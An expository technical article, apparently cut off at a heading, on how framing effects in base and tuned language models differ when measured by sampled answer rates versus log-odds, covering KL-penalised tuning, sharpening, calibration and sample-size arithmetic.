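# Measuring behavioural effects with log-probabilities and sampled outputs in base and tuned language models

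## Base models, tuned models and two ways to measure an effect

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further on instructions, preferences or rewards to produce a tuned model, such as a chat assistant. Researchers test both kinds with behavioural experiments, many of them taken from psychology. They change one feature of a prompt, hold the rest fixed and look for a change in the answers. Sometimes the answers change in only one of the two models. This doesn't necessarily mean that tuning created or removed a tendency, because an experimenter can measure a model's answer from either the text it writes or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and the two methods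 can give different results.

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a question about a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people. In the gain wording, Programme A saves 200 people for certain, while Programme B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss wording, 400 people die for certain under A, and there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies under B. The outcomes are identical, but 72% of people chose A in the gain wording and 22% chose it in the loss wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) quotes these figures from the original study. A researcher can put the same question to a language model and ask for a one-letter answer. The gain wording is then the control condition, the loss wording is the treatment, and the effect is the difference between the model's answers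 in the two.

### Logits, probabilities and temperature

Models handle text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a number that the user sets, then

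p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose an invented base model has a vocabulary of only four tokens. After the gain wording, its logits are 1.2 for "A", 0.8 for "B", 1.0 for "The" and 0.5 for "Which". At T = 1, the exponentials are 3.32, 2.23, 2.72 and 1.65. Dividing each by their sum, 9.91, gives probabilities of 33.5%, 22.5%, 27.4% and 16.6%. "The" and "Which" stand for the many ways the text might continue without answering, such as a discussion of the two programmes or the next question on an exam sheet.

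A decoder picks one token, appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which depend on the temperature, T. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a four-token example in which the leading token has a probability of 45% at T = 2, 64% at T = 1 and 87% at T = 0.5, with the same logits throughout. T divides every logit, and therefore every gap between logits, so halving T doubles the gaps.

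Some experimenters sample at temperatures other than T = 1. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two wordings of a voting dilemma at a temperature of 0.1, and the share of replies choosing option B rose from 4.3% with one wording to 68.8% with the other. At that temperature, a model that favours one option by half a logit (62% to 38% at T = 1) will choose it in about 99% of samples. Such rates therefore mostly show which option each model ranks first, and reveal little about how strongly the model prefers it.

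### From base model to tuned model

Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, trains the model to match how often each continuation occurs in the data. If six in ten documents continue one way and four in ten another, the best prediction is 60/40, and a model that puts 99% on the more common continuation has a higher training loss. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) says that many continuations are plausible, so the model has to spread its probability over them.

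Tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but in example dialogues and typically only in the assistant's turns. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred by a person or another model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the model from before DPO as the baseline. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring function grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be a second model fitted to human preferences or a program that checks, for example, the result of a calculation.

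The developers of the open-weight Olmo 3 models released a checkpoint after every training stage, so the stages can be compared. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run. The version built for step-by-step reasoning was then trained on roughly 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 RL prompts. It kept 38% of the base model's diversity of meaning across repeated answers, whereas versions that went straight from the base model to RL kept 93% on average. Nearly all of the reasoning version's loss occurred during SFT. The term "tuned" therefore covers rather different models.

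None of these later stages trains the model to match the frequencies of everything people might write. SFT uses a much narrower range of text. DPO and RL favour better answers, which does not by itself keep the second-best answer at its natural rate. The tuned model's output distribution therefore tends to be more concentrated than the base model's, even before an experimenter changes the prompt.

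Entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures in nats how widely probability is spread across the tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability, 0.69 for a fair coin and 1.39 for four equally likely tokens. The invented base model has an entropy of 1.35 after the gain wording, which is nearly the maximum. If tuning moves its logits to 6.0 for "A", 0.5 for "B", −1.0 for "The" and −1.5 for "Which", "A" has 99.4% of the probability and the entropy falls to 0.04.

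G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a tuned model, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token when processing its own chat replies, but 1.74 nats when processing ordinary web text. They left the chat template, the role markers and formatting normally used in a tuned model's input, out of the web text. So the concentration of a model's next-token probabilities depends on context as well as training, and a tuned model given a bare text prompt may not be in the same state as in normal use.

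### Counting answers and reading probabilities

In the example, the loss wording swaps the base model's logits for "A" and "B" and raises the tuned model's logit for "B" from 0.5 to 1.3. Everything else stays the same.

| | Base, gain | Base, loss | Tuned, gain | Tuned, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "A" (sure) | 33.5% | 22.5% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Probability of "B" (gamble) | 22.5% | 33.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
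| Option mass ("A" plus "B") | 56% | 56% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| "B" as a share of "A" and "B" | 40% | 60% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Log-odds of "B" against "A" | −0.4 | +0.4 | −5.5 | −4.7 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The obvious method is to sample many answers and calculate the share that show the behaviour, called the sampled rate. With 100 samples per wording, the base model would choose the gamble about 22 times under the gain wording and 33 or 34 times under the loss wording. The tuned model would on average choose it less than once under either wording, and in about a quarter of such experiments it would never choose it. An experimenter who relied only on these counts would report a framing effect in the base model and none in the tuned model.

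Tuned models can show framing effects in their sampled answers. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six tuned models the outbreak question and three similar scenarios at T = 1, with 120 runs per wording for each model. The models chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. Under the gain wording, however, four of the six chose it at least 97% of the time. If all 120 answers are the sure option, the count cannot distinguish a 1% chance of choosing the gamble from a one-in-a-million chance.

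Counting replies also requires a rule for those that name neither option. Wang and Zhang kept these replies in the denominator, and excluding them would raise their figure from 68.8% to 76.5%.

Another option is to take the single most likely answer, which needs no repeated sampling. In the example, the base model's top answer flips from "A" to "B" if one looks only at the two letters, while the tuned model's stays at "A". With this measure, a shift counts fully if it crosses the midpoint and not at all otherwise. Imperatrice and colleagues saw this with Jev, a model that returns probabilities over listed options instead of text. The sure option was Jev's top answer in 100% of gain-worded trials and 97% of loss-worded ones, yet the mean probability of the gamble rose by 34 points. Judging by Jev's confidence scores, the probability of the sure option fell from about 95% to about 60%, which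 still left it as the top answer.

An experimenter with access to the probabilities can read them at the position where the answer begins. The log-odds of the gamble are ln(p_B / p_A), which at T = 1 is the logit of "B" minus the logit of "A". The log-odds effect is the treatment log-odds minus the control log-odds. It is +0.8 nats in both invented models, so the loss wording multiplies the odds of the gamble by about 2.2 in each. The rates look so different because a given shift in log-odds changes a rate far less near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

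Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this measure on six base models and their tuned versions, which had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Counting answers would have been of little use, because in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. One manipulation changed the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80%. A judge who took that share as the prior probability would shift their log-odds by 2.77 nats. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 nats, and five of the six tuned models by 3.67 to 10.93. Some of this increase is due to scale, since the tuned models' log-odds also varied much more from text to text. A larger shift therefore does not by itself mean that the tuned model gives the base rate more weight relative to other evidence.

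Log-odds leave out everything except the listed answers, so the total probability on those answers, the option mass, has to be reported too. Researchers often rescale the options to sum to one. For the base model, this gives answer-option likelihoods of 40% and 60%, which hide the fact that 44% of its probability lay elsewhere. Some of that 44% may be the same answer in other words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although they mean the same thing. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), such competition cannot change which answer wins if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. The tuned model easily meets this condition, but the base model does not, with 44% outside and a gap of 11 points.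 As precautions, Laubrock added up the probabilities of each answer's spellings with and without a leading space, and excluded conditions with an option mass below 30% from the statistical comparisons.

An answer such as "Programme A" is more than one token, so its tokens' log-probabilities have to be combined. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, define the log-probability of a string as the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02 nats, a probability of 36%. These sums favour short answers, so some researchers divide by the number of tokens or bytes. Scoring letters and scoring whole answers can give quite different results. On a set of science questions, Biderman and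 colleagues measured 38.0% accuracy for the base model GPT-NeoX-20B with a fill-in format that scores the answer text, and 26.6% with a lettered multiple-choice format. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with the fill-in format and 81.3% with the lettered one.

Many commercial interfaces do not expose log-probabilities, according to the same paper. Counting sampled outputs is often the only method available for those models, so comparisons that need probabilities mostly use open-weight models.

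### Absent or suppressed

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on risky choices and found that gain and loss wording affects conversational models but not reasoning models. When an effect appears in one model but not another, as here, there are at least two possible explanations. The effect may be absent, in which case the manipulation does not change the second model's probabilities either. Or it may be suppressed, in which case the manipulation still changes the probabilities, but tuning has made one answer so much more likely than the others that samples no longer show the change.

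The invented tuned model is a case of suppression. A second tuned model with log-odds of −5.5 under both wordings would also almost never choose the gamble, and a hundred samples per wording could not distinguish it from the first. The log-odds do distinguish them, since the effect is 0.8 in the first model and zero in the second.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT2-medium less toxic. They found that the capabilities behind the toxic text were still there inside the network, and the model merely bypassed them. A simple intervention brought the toxic behaviour back.

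A base model may fail to show an effect because of how it is tested. Base models do not reliably follow bare instructions, so the experiments in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave the base model three worked question-and-answer pairs before the test question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model which cannot answer a false-belief test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. A difference between the base and tuned models may also come from the prompt format if the tuned model gets its chat template and the base model gets plain text, so Laubrock based the main comparison on an identical plain prompt.

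Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest treating string probabilities as a model's competence and its prompted behaviour as its performance. That is a reasonable default for questions about what tuning did to a model. It is less obviously right for questions about use, because the suppressed effect in the example amounts to one extra gamble in about 200 answers, which few users would notice. A change in the probabilities may also not be the effect a researcher was looking for. When Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev an adapted version of the framing problem, it chose the sure option in all 1,000 trials, and the loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points on average, the opposite of its effect on human choices.

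## How tuning changes sampled rates and log-odds

In the invented example, tuning lowered the log-odds of the gamble by the same 5.1 nats under both wordings, so the framing effect was no longer visible in the samples, although its size in log-odds was unchanged. The mathematics of tuning on preferences or rewards gives a reason to expect this pattern, but it also allows tuning to magnify every effect in the model or to change one particular effect.

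### The optimum under a KL penalty

A model trained only to score highly would drift towards whatever text gets the highest scores, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the tuned model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned probability to the reference probability. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), β determines how much reward is needed to justify a given divergence from the reference model.

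For a single prompt x, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability for a whole response y, π(y) the tuned model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

while the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution, using a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce the sum. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

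r(y) − β (ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, or

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal tuned model therefore keeps the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's. For the gamble B and the sure option A,

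tuned log-odds = reference log-odds + [r(x, B) − r(x, A)] / β

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference log-odds as the prior and the reward gap divided by β as the evidence.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, however small β is. They also point out that if the rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the gap in reward, and at a β of 0.001 effectively only one answer remains.

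Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. When the reward comes from human raters, the standard reward model makes the difference in reward between two answers equal to the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 80% of raters prefer the first answer, the difference is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Dividing by a β of 0.1 gives a log-odds shift of 13.9 nats, so if the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the tuned model gives the first 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that DPO has the same optimum.

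The examples below use the base model as the reference. In practice, the reference is often a model that has already been through SFT, and the formula then describes only the change since SFT.

### A shift that leaves the effect intact

Among answers that name one of the two options, another base model might choose the gamble 40% of the time under the gain wording and 55% under the loss wording. The log-odds of choosing the gamble would be −0.41 and +0.20, a difference of 0.61 nats.

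If the reward gap divided by β is −6 under both wordings, the tuned log-odds are −6.41 and −5.80. The effect is still 0.61 nats because tuning lowers both log-odds by 6. But the rates are now 0.165% and 0.302%, so the difference between them has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 0.14.

A six-nat shift in the log-odds does not require a strong preference among raters. At a β of 0.1, it corresponds to a reward gap of 0.6, which the reward model would learn if about 65% of raters preferred the sure option. At a β of 0.01, 51.5% would be enough.

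An experimenter who counts answers needs far more of them after such a shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₀ and p₁ at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation for the number of answers per wording is

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. For the base model this gives about 170. For the shifted model it gives about 19,500, among which the experimenter would expect roughly 32 gambles under one wording and 59 under the other. Once the rates are this low, each further nat multiplies the requirement by about 2.7, so a shift of −8 would need about 144,000 answers per wording.

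With the 170 answers that were enough for the base model, the experimenter would see no gambles under either wording about 45% of the time. A null result at that sample size is therefore almost no evidence about whether the effect survived tuning.

Sampling can also miss an effect in the base model. If the model's option mass is 0.02, only one reply in 50 names an option, so collecting 170 valid answers takes about 8,500 samples per wording. Keeping the other replies in the denominator lowers the rates to 0.8% and 1.1% and raises the number of samples needed to about 16,400 per wording. A researcher who draws a few hundred samples from each model could then find the effect in neither, or only in the tuned one.

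Tuning can raise the option mass by the same mechanism that suppresses the gamble. Raising it from 2% to 99% shifts the log-odds of answering in the required format by 8.5 nats, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 at a β of 0.1. Reading the probabilities avoids having to discard samples that aren't in that format. But when the option mass is 0.02, the log-odds between the options describe only 2% of what the model would write, so some researchers only keep items with an option mass of at least 80%.

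### Sharpening

In the shift, the reward had no connection with how probable each answer already was. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to favour typical text, meaning text that a base model finds likely. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π₀(y|x)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. Here r_true is how good the response really is for the task and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

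π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

so the tuned log-odds are γ times the reference log-odds, plus the gap in true quality divided by β. If that gap is the same in both conditions, tuning multiplies every log-odds effect by γ. When many answers are equally good, only the power remains, and the model concentrates on whatever the base model already found most likely. This would help to explain why tuned models asked for random draws keep returning to a few answers.

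With γ = 4 and no gap in true quality, the example's log-odds go from −0.41 and +0.20 to −1.62 and +0.80. The rates become 16% and 69%, a difference of 53 points instead of 15, and about ten answers per wording would be enough to detect it. The log-odds effect also grows, from 0.61 to 2.42 nats. Sharpening therefore inflates the effect on both scales, so switching from rates to log-odds does not remove the problem.

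Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from a preference dataset, each pair having the same correctness rating for both responses. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Across four more datasets and five base models, annotators preferred the more likely response in 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 annotated one of those datasets, so the tendency is not limited to human annotators.

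These estimates don't translate directly into a value for γ. Inserting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 gives 6.7, but the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of N tokens, the exponent γ is 1 + α/(βN), which is only 1.03 at 200 tokens. It would be 6.7 for a one-token answer if the same α applied, but nobody fitted α to one-token answers. The evidence supports the direction of the bias much better than its size in a multiple-choice experiment.

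Reading γ as a temperature has a related complication. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power is different from lowering the temperature token by token. This matters for measurement because the two can move an answer's share in opposite directions. In a variation on their example, suppose a base model answers "A" 40% of the time, always followed by the same explanation, and "B" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely explanations. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 0.16 for "A" and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for "B", so the share of "A" rises to 57%. Halving the temperature at the first letter gives 0.16 for "A" and 0.36 for "B", so the share of "A" falls to 31%.

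The log-odds of the first letter are therefore guaranteed to follow these formulas only if the letter is the whole answer. If an explanation follows, the tuned probability of "B" depends on the rewards of all the explanations that could come after it. Asking for only one letter can reduce the problem, though training on long responses may still have affected the probabilities of the letters.

A training method developed by Slocum and colleagues can avoid sharpening. It splits the KL penalty into a reward for entropy and a penalty for diverging from the reference model. When the first term has twice the weight of the second, the optimum raises the reference distribution to the power of one half, which would cut the 0.61-nat effect to 0.30.

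### When the effect itself changes

So far the reward gap has been the same under both wordings. In general it depends on the prompt, and the effect after tuning, without any typicality bias, is

tuned effect = base effect + [gap in treatment − gap in control] / β

The last term is a real change in how the model responds to the manipulation. This could happen if, for example, raters dislike a gamble more when the prompt mentions deaths. Raters may instead penalise any answer that depends on the wording, in which case training works directly against the effect.

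Because β is small, the effect can disappear or reverse even if the gap differs only slightly from one wording to the other. In the example with a β of 0.1, suppose 64.6% of raters prefer the sure option under the gain wording and 65.9% prefer it under the loss wording. The gaps then differ by 0.06, which is 0.61 nats after division by β, and the effect disappears. If the second figure were 67.3%, the effect would be as large as before but in the opposite direction.

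Tuning therefore preserves the effect exactly only if the reward treats the two wordings identically, to within about a percentage point of rater preference. This pure shift is a useful reference point, but it is not a reason to assume that any given effect survived tuning.

### How closely real training follows the formula

All of this describes an optimum over whole responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that developers of large language models do not compute the exact optimum, because there are too many possible responses to enumerate. RL samples some of them, so it only approximates the optimum.

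According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when β is small and the network cannot represent the optimal distribution, training tends towards a model that produces fewer and fewer different valid outputs. The penalty, which is meant to preserve the base model's diversity, no longer does so under these conditions.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses a simplified model of training on expected reward alone. In this model, the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at a rate of p_i a_i − p_j a_j, where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30% and a wrong one has 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.2,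 but the products are 0.10 and 0.06, so the ratio of the more common correct answer's probability to the other's grows even though their rewards are equal.

In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, training with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, put most of the probability on one region. At the theoretical optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers would not have changed. A KL penalty opposes this drift, so the finding matters most where the penalty is weak or absent. The drift would look like sharpening in a comparison of log-odds, even if the raters had no bias towards typical text.

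Some researchers think RL with automatically checked answers does little more than sharpen the base model. Without any training, Karan and Du sampled from an approximation to the sharpened base distribution, nearly matching an RL-trained model on a set of maths problems and beating it on a coding test. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that such samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and that drawing several answers and keeping the best recreates most of the gain. When they trained a base model to match the sharpened distribution much more closely, the improvements were noisy and specific to certain models and tasks. Similar test scores are therefore weak evidence that RL and sharpening produce the same log-odds.

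The KL formula describes SFT less well than it describes RL because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the two optimise different objectives. SFT trains the model to cover the example responses, and its optimum is the distribution of those examples, with no separate term for the base model's preferences. If any of the base model's log-odds remain after SFT, it is because training was short or the examples did not bear on the question. In the Olmo 3 reasoning model, nearly all of the loss of diversity occurred during SFT, so the KL formula could not by itself account for the difference between that model and its base.

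### Telling the patterns apart

When an effect measured on a single scenario grows from 0.61 to 2.42 nats, there are at least two possible explanations. Tuning may have multiplied all log-odds by four, or the reward gap may have differed between the wordings by 1.82 nats times β. A researcher needs other items to decide between them.

Researchers can estimate sharpening and shift by plotting tuned log-odds against base log-odds for many items in the control condition and fitting a straight line. The slope estimates γ, and the intercept estimates the average shift. Suppose three items have base log-odds of −1, 0 and +1. A shift of −6 changes these to −7, −6 and −5, which gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of −6. Sharpening with γ = 4 instead changes them to −4, 0 and +4, which gives a slope of 4 and an intercept of 0. Dividing the tuned effect by the slope puts it on the base model's scale.

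| | Control rate | Treatment rate | Log-odds effect | Slope | Intercept | Effect ÷ slope | Answers needed per wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 55% | 0.61 | – | – | – | 170 |
| Shift | 0.165% | 0.302% | 0.61 | 1 | −6 | 0.61 | 19,500 |
| Sharpening | 16% | 69% | 2.42 | 4 | 0 | 0.61 | 10 |
| Shift and sharpening | 0.05% | 0.55% | 2.42 | 4 | −6 | 0.61 | 1,900 |
| Shift and effect removed | 0.165% | 0.165% | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0 | No number suffices |

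In the first three tuned models, the effect divided by the slope equals the base model's effect. The last model has the same slope, intercept and control rate as the shifted one, so the loss of the effect is visible only in its log-odds in the treatment condition.

Fitting a slope and an intercept to logits is an old technique. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes Platt scaling, which corrects a classifier's confidence, as learning both a scale and a shift, whereas temperature scaling learns only the scale. Here the target is another model's log-odds instead of the correct answers.

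The line is best fitted without the treatment condition, because a real change in the effect would otherwise influence the slope used to correct it. The base log-odds also need to vary across items, or the slope can't be estimated. If much of that variation is irrelevant, such as a preference for the letter "A" that the tuned model lacks, the fitted slope will be too shallow and the corrected effect too large. Randomising which option gets which letter helps.

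A slope above one doesn't show what caused it. If the base model already tends to give good answers higher probability, tuning on ratings that reward only quality will also widen the gaps between likely and unlikely answers. If the points scatter widely around the line, tuning has affected items differently, and dividing by a single number gives a poor correction for any particular item. The correction is worth making in cases like Laubrock's tuned models, whose response to the stated base rate grew along with the overall spread of their log-odds.

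### Effects on different scales

Social scientists had the same difficulty when comparing groups of people. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, measures an effect in log-odds. One can imagine each answer as the result of a continuous tendency plus random influences that the researcher did not measure, where the answer is "yes" if the total is above zero. The regression can only recover a factor's effect on this tendency divided by the spread of the random influences. If a factor matters equally in two groups but the spread is twice as large in one, the factor's coefficient will be half as large in that group.

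Paul Allison described this problem in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (1999), using the example of promotion among male and female scientists. A difference between the men's and women's coefficients for published articles could mean that articles counted for more in one group, or that unmeasured influences varied more in the other. Carina Mood, in *Logistic Regression* (2010), extended the warning to comparisons across samples, points in time and models with different variables.

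The parallel with language models is close, because sampling at temperature T is equivalent to adding random noise to each logit, with a spread proportional to T, and then picking the token with the highest total. A sharpened model behaves like a group with less noise. Its log-odds effects are larger throughout, so a researcher who compared it directly with the base model would mistake this general difference for a stronger response to one manipulation. With language models, unlike with people, an experimenter can estimate the difference in scale directly by obtaining log-odds for hundreds of items from both models.

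Even without sharpening, an effect can correctly be described as shrinking, growing or staying the same, depending on the scale. In the shift example, the rate rises by 15 percentage points in the base model and by 0.14 of a percentage point in the tuned one, so the effect shrinks in absolute terms. It grows as a ratio, from 1.38 in the base model to 1.83 in the tuned one, and is unchanged in log-odds.

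An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when framing matters more in one model than in another. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus pointed out in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978) that some interactions disappear when the researcher stretches or compresses the measurement scale, so a claim about them depends on having chosen the right scale. A reversal remains under any such change. If the loss wording makes the gamble more likely in the base model and less likely in the tuned one, this is true in percentages, ratios and log-odds. An interaction also remains if the effect on a given item is exactly zero in one model and positive in the other.

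Claims that tuning removed or reversed an effect on a given item therefore need fewer assumptions than claims that it weakened or strengthened one. One reason to use log-odds when measuring weakening or strengthening is that a reward under a KL penalty shifts them additively.

### Recalibrating with one temperature

If tuning only sharpened a model, raising the temperature should undo the change. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported an early result of this kind for calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. The paper's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A model tuned from them with RL on human feedback (RLHF) looked very poorly calibrated, but dividing its logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely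 fixed this on three separate evaluations.

Kadavath and colleagues also recalled an earlier finding that RLHF models had gender-bias scores very similar to those of a base model at a lower temperature. We would expect both results if tuning had multiplied the log-odds by a roughly constant factor. They called the calibration test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

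Later studies found less consistent effects. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's log-probabilities. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found no significant further harm to calibration when RLHF followed instruction tuning. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that the degree of miscalibration after RLHF varies, and developed a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. The method improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

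More recently, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, chose the temperature that brought a tuned model's answer probabilities closest to its base model's. Fitting to all questions made the tuned model underconfident, because the two models preferred different answers on some of them. When such a question has two options, the tuned model's probabilities are closest to the base model's at 50/50, which requires an infinite temperature. Leaving those questions out mostly fixed this. With a separate temperature for each of 57 subjects, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Gemma-3-12B-Instruct fell from 23.7 to 8.6 percentage points.

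*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) brought the excluded questions back with reduced weights. On medical exam questions, a single temperature lowered the calibration error of a tuned Gemma 3 model from 38.0 to 4.5 points, and the average error over 12 tuned models was 5.1 points. Large improvements from adjusting one number suggest that excess scale accounts for much of the overconfidence.

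The same study gives the clearest evidence that tuning does more than rescale the logits. In the median pair of models, the base and tuned versions had different top answers on 28.9% of the medical questions and 46.7% of a set of maths questions. Dividing all logits by a positive number never changes which is highest, so tuning must have changed the order of the answers on those questions, and no temperature will restore the base model's top answer. A well-calibrated tuned model can still differ from its base model in the effects a psychologist would measure, because calibration only compares confidence with accuracy over many questions.

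*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives an example outside multiple choice. Tuned models preferred confident phrasing to hedged phrasing, even at the maximum temperature. Raising the temperature weakens a preference that tuning has shifted but doesn't reverse it. A widely used open reward model scored confident phrases 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, the sort of gap that produces a shift.

Raising the temperature until the entropy matches that of the training data does not help either. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that a temperature of about 1.9 gave an OLMo model's outputs the same entropy as its training data, but the distributions still did not match. Higher temperatures also damage long text. Slocum and colleagues found many non-words in stories that a DPO model wrote at a temperature of 1.4.

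### Sampling noise and variation between items

Reading log-probabilities removes sampling error. A single pass through the network gives the probability of a one-letter answer to a given prompt, exact except for small numerical differences between computers. Two passes therefore replace the 39,000 samples that the shifted model would need.

However, the result is exact only for that prompt. A claim about framing in general covers many scenarios, and the effect will be larger in some than in others. Suppose it averages 0.61 nats across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 1. Detecting the average with 80% power then takes about 22 scenarios, even though each measurement is free of sampling noise. More samples from the same scenario would not reduce this number. Chandramouli and Gernand's study used only four scenarios, so it provides limited evidence about others.

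With log-odds, shifts and sharpening do not affect the number of scenarios needed. A shift that is the same under both wordings cancels within each scenario, even if it differs between scenarios. Sharpening with γ = 4 raises the average effect to 2.42 and the standard deviation to 4, but their ratio stays the same. This is a practical advantage over rates, for which the same two changes changed the number of answers needed from 170 to 19,500 or to 10.

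Averaging rates over scenarios also gives the scenarios unequal influence. Suppose the base model's rates are 40% in one condition and 55% in the other for each of 20 scenarios, and tuning lowers the log-odds by 10 nats in 19 scenarios and leaves one unchanged. The tuned model's average rate then rises by only about 0.75 percentage points between the conditions, and nearly all of that rise comes from the unchanged scenario. The average log-odds effect is still 0.61, and each scenario contributes equally to it.

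## Asking models for random draws

A request for a random draw has a known target, unlike a framing experiment, which has no correct rate of gambles. If a prompt asks for a fair coin flip, half of the answers should be heads. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the total variation (TV) distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the target share for each answer. A perfect match has a distance of zero. A model that always answers heads has a distance of 0.5, and one that always answers 3 when it should pick evenly from 1 to 5 has a distance of 0.8. Even a perfect random generator would score about 0.06 when picking from 1 to 5 with 200 draws, because of sampling noise.

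### Sampled draws

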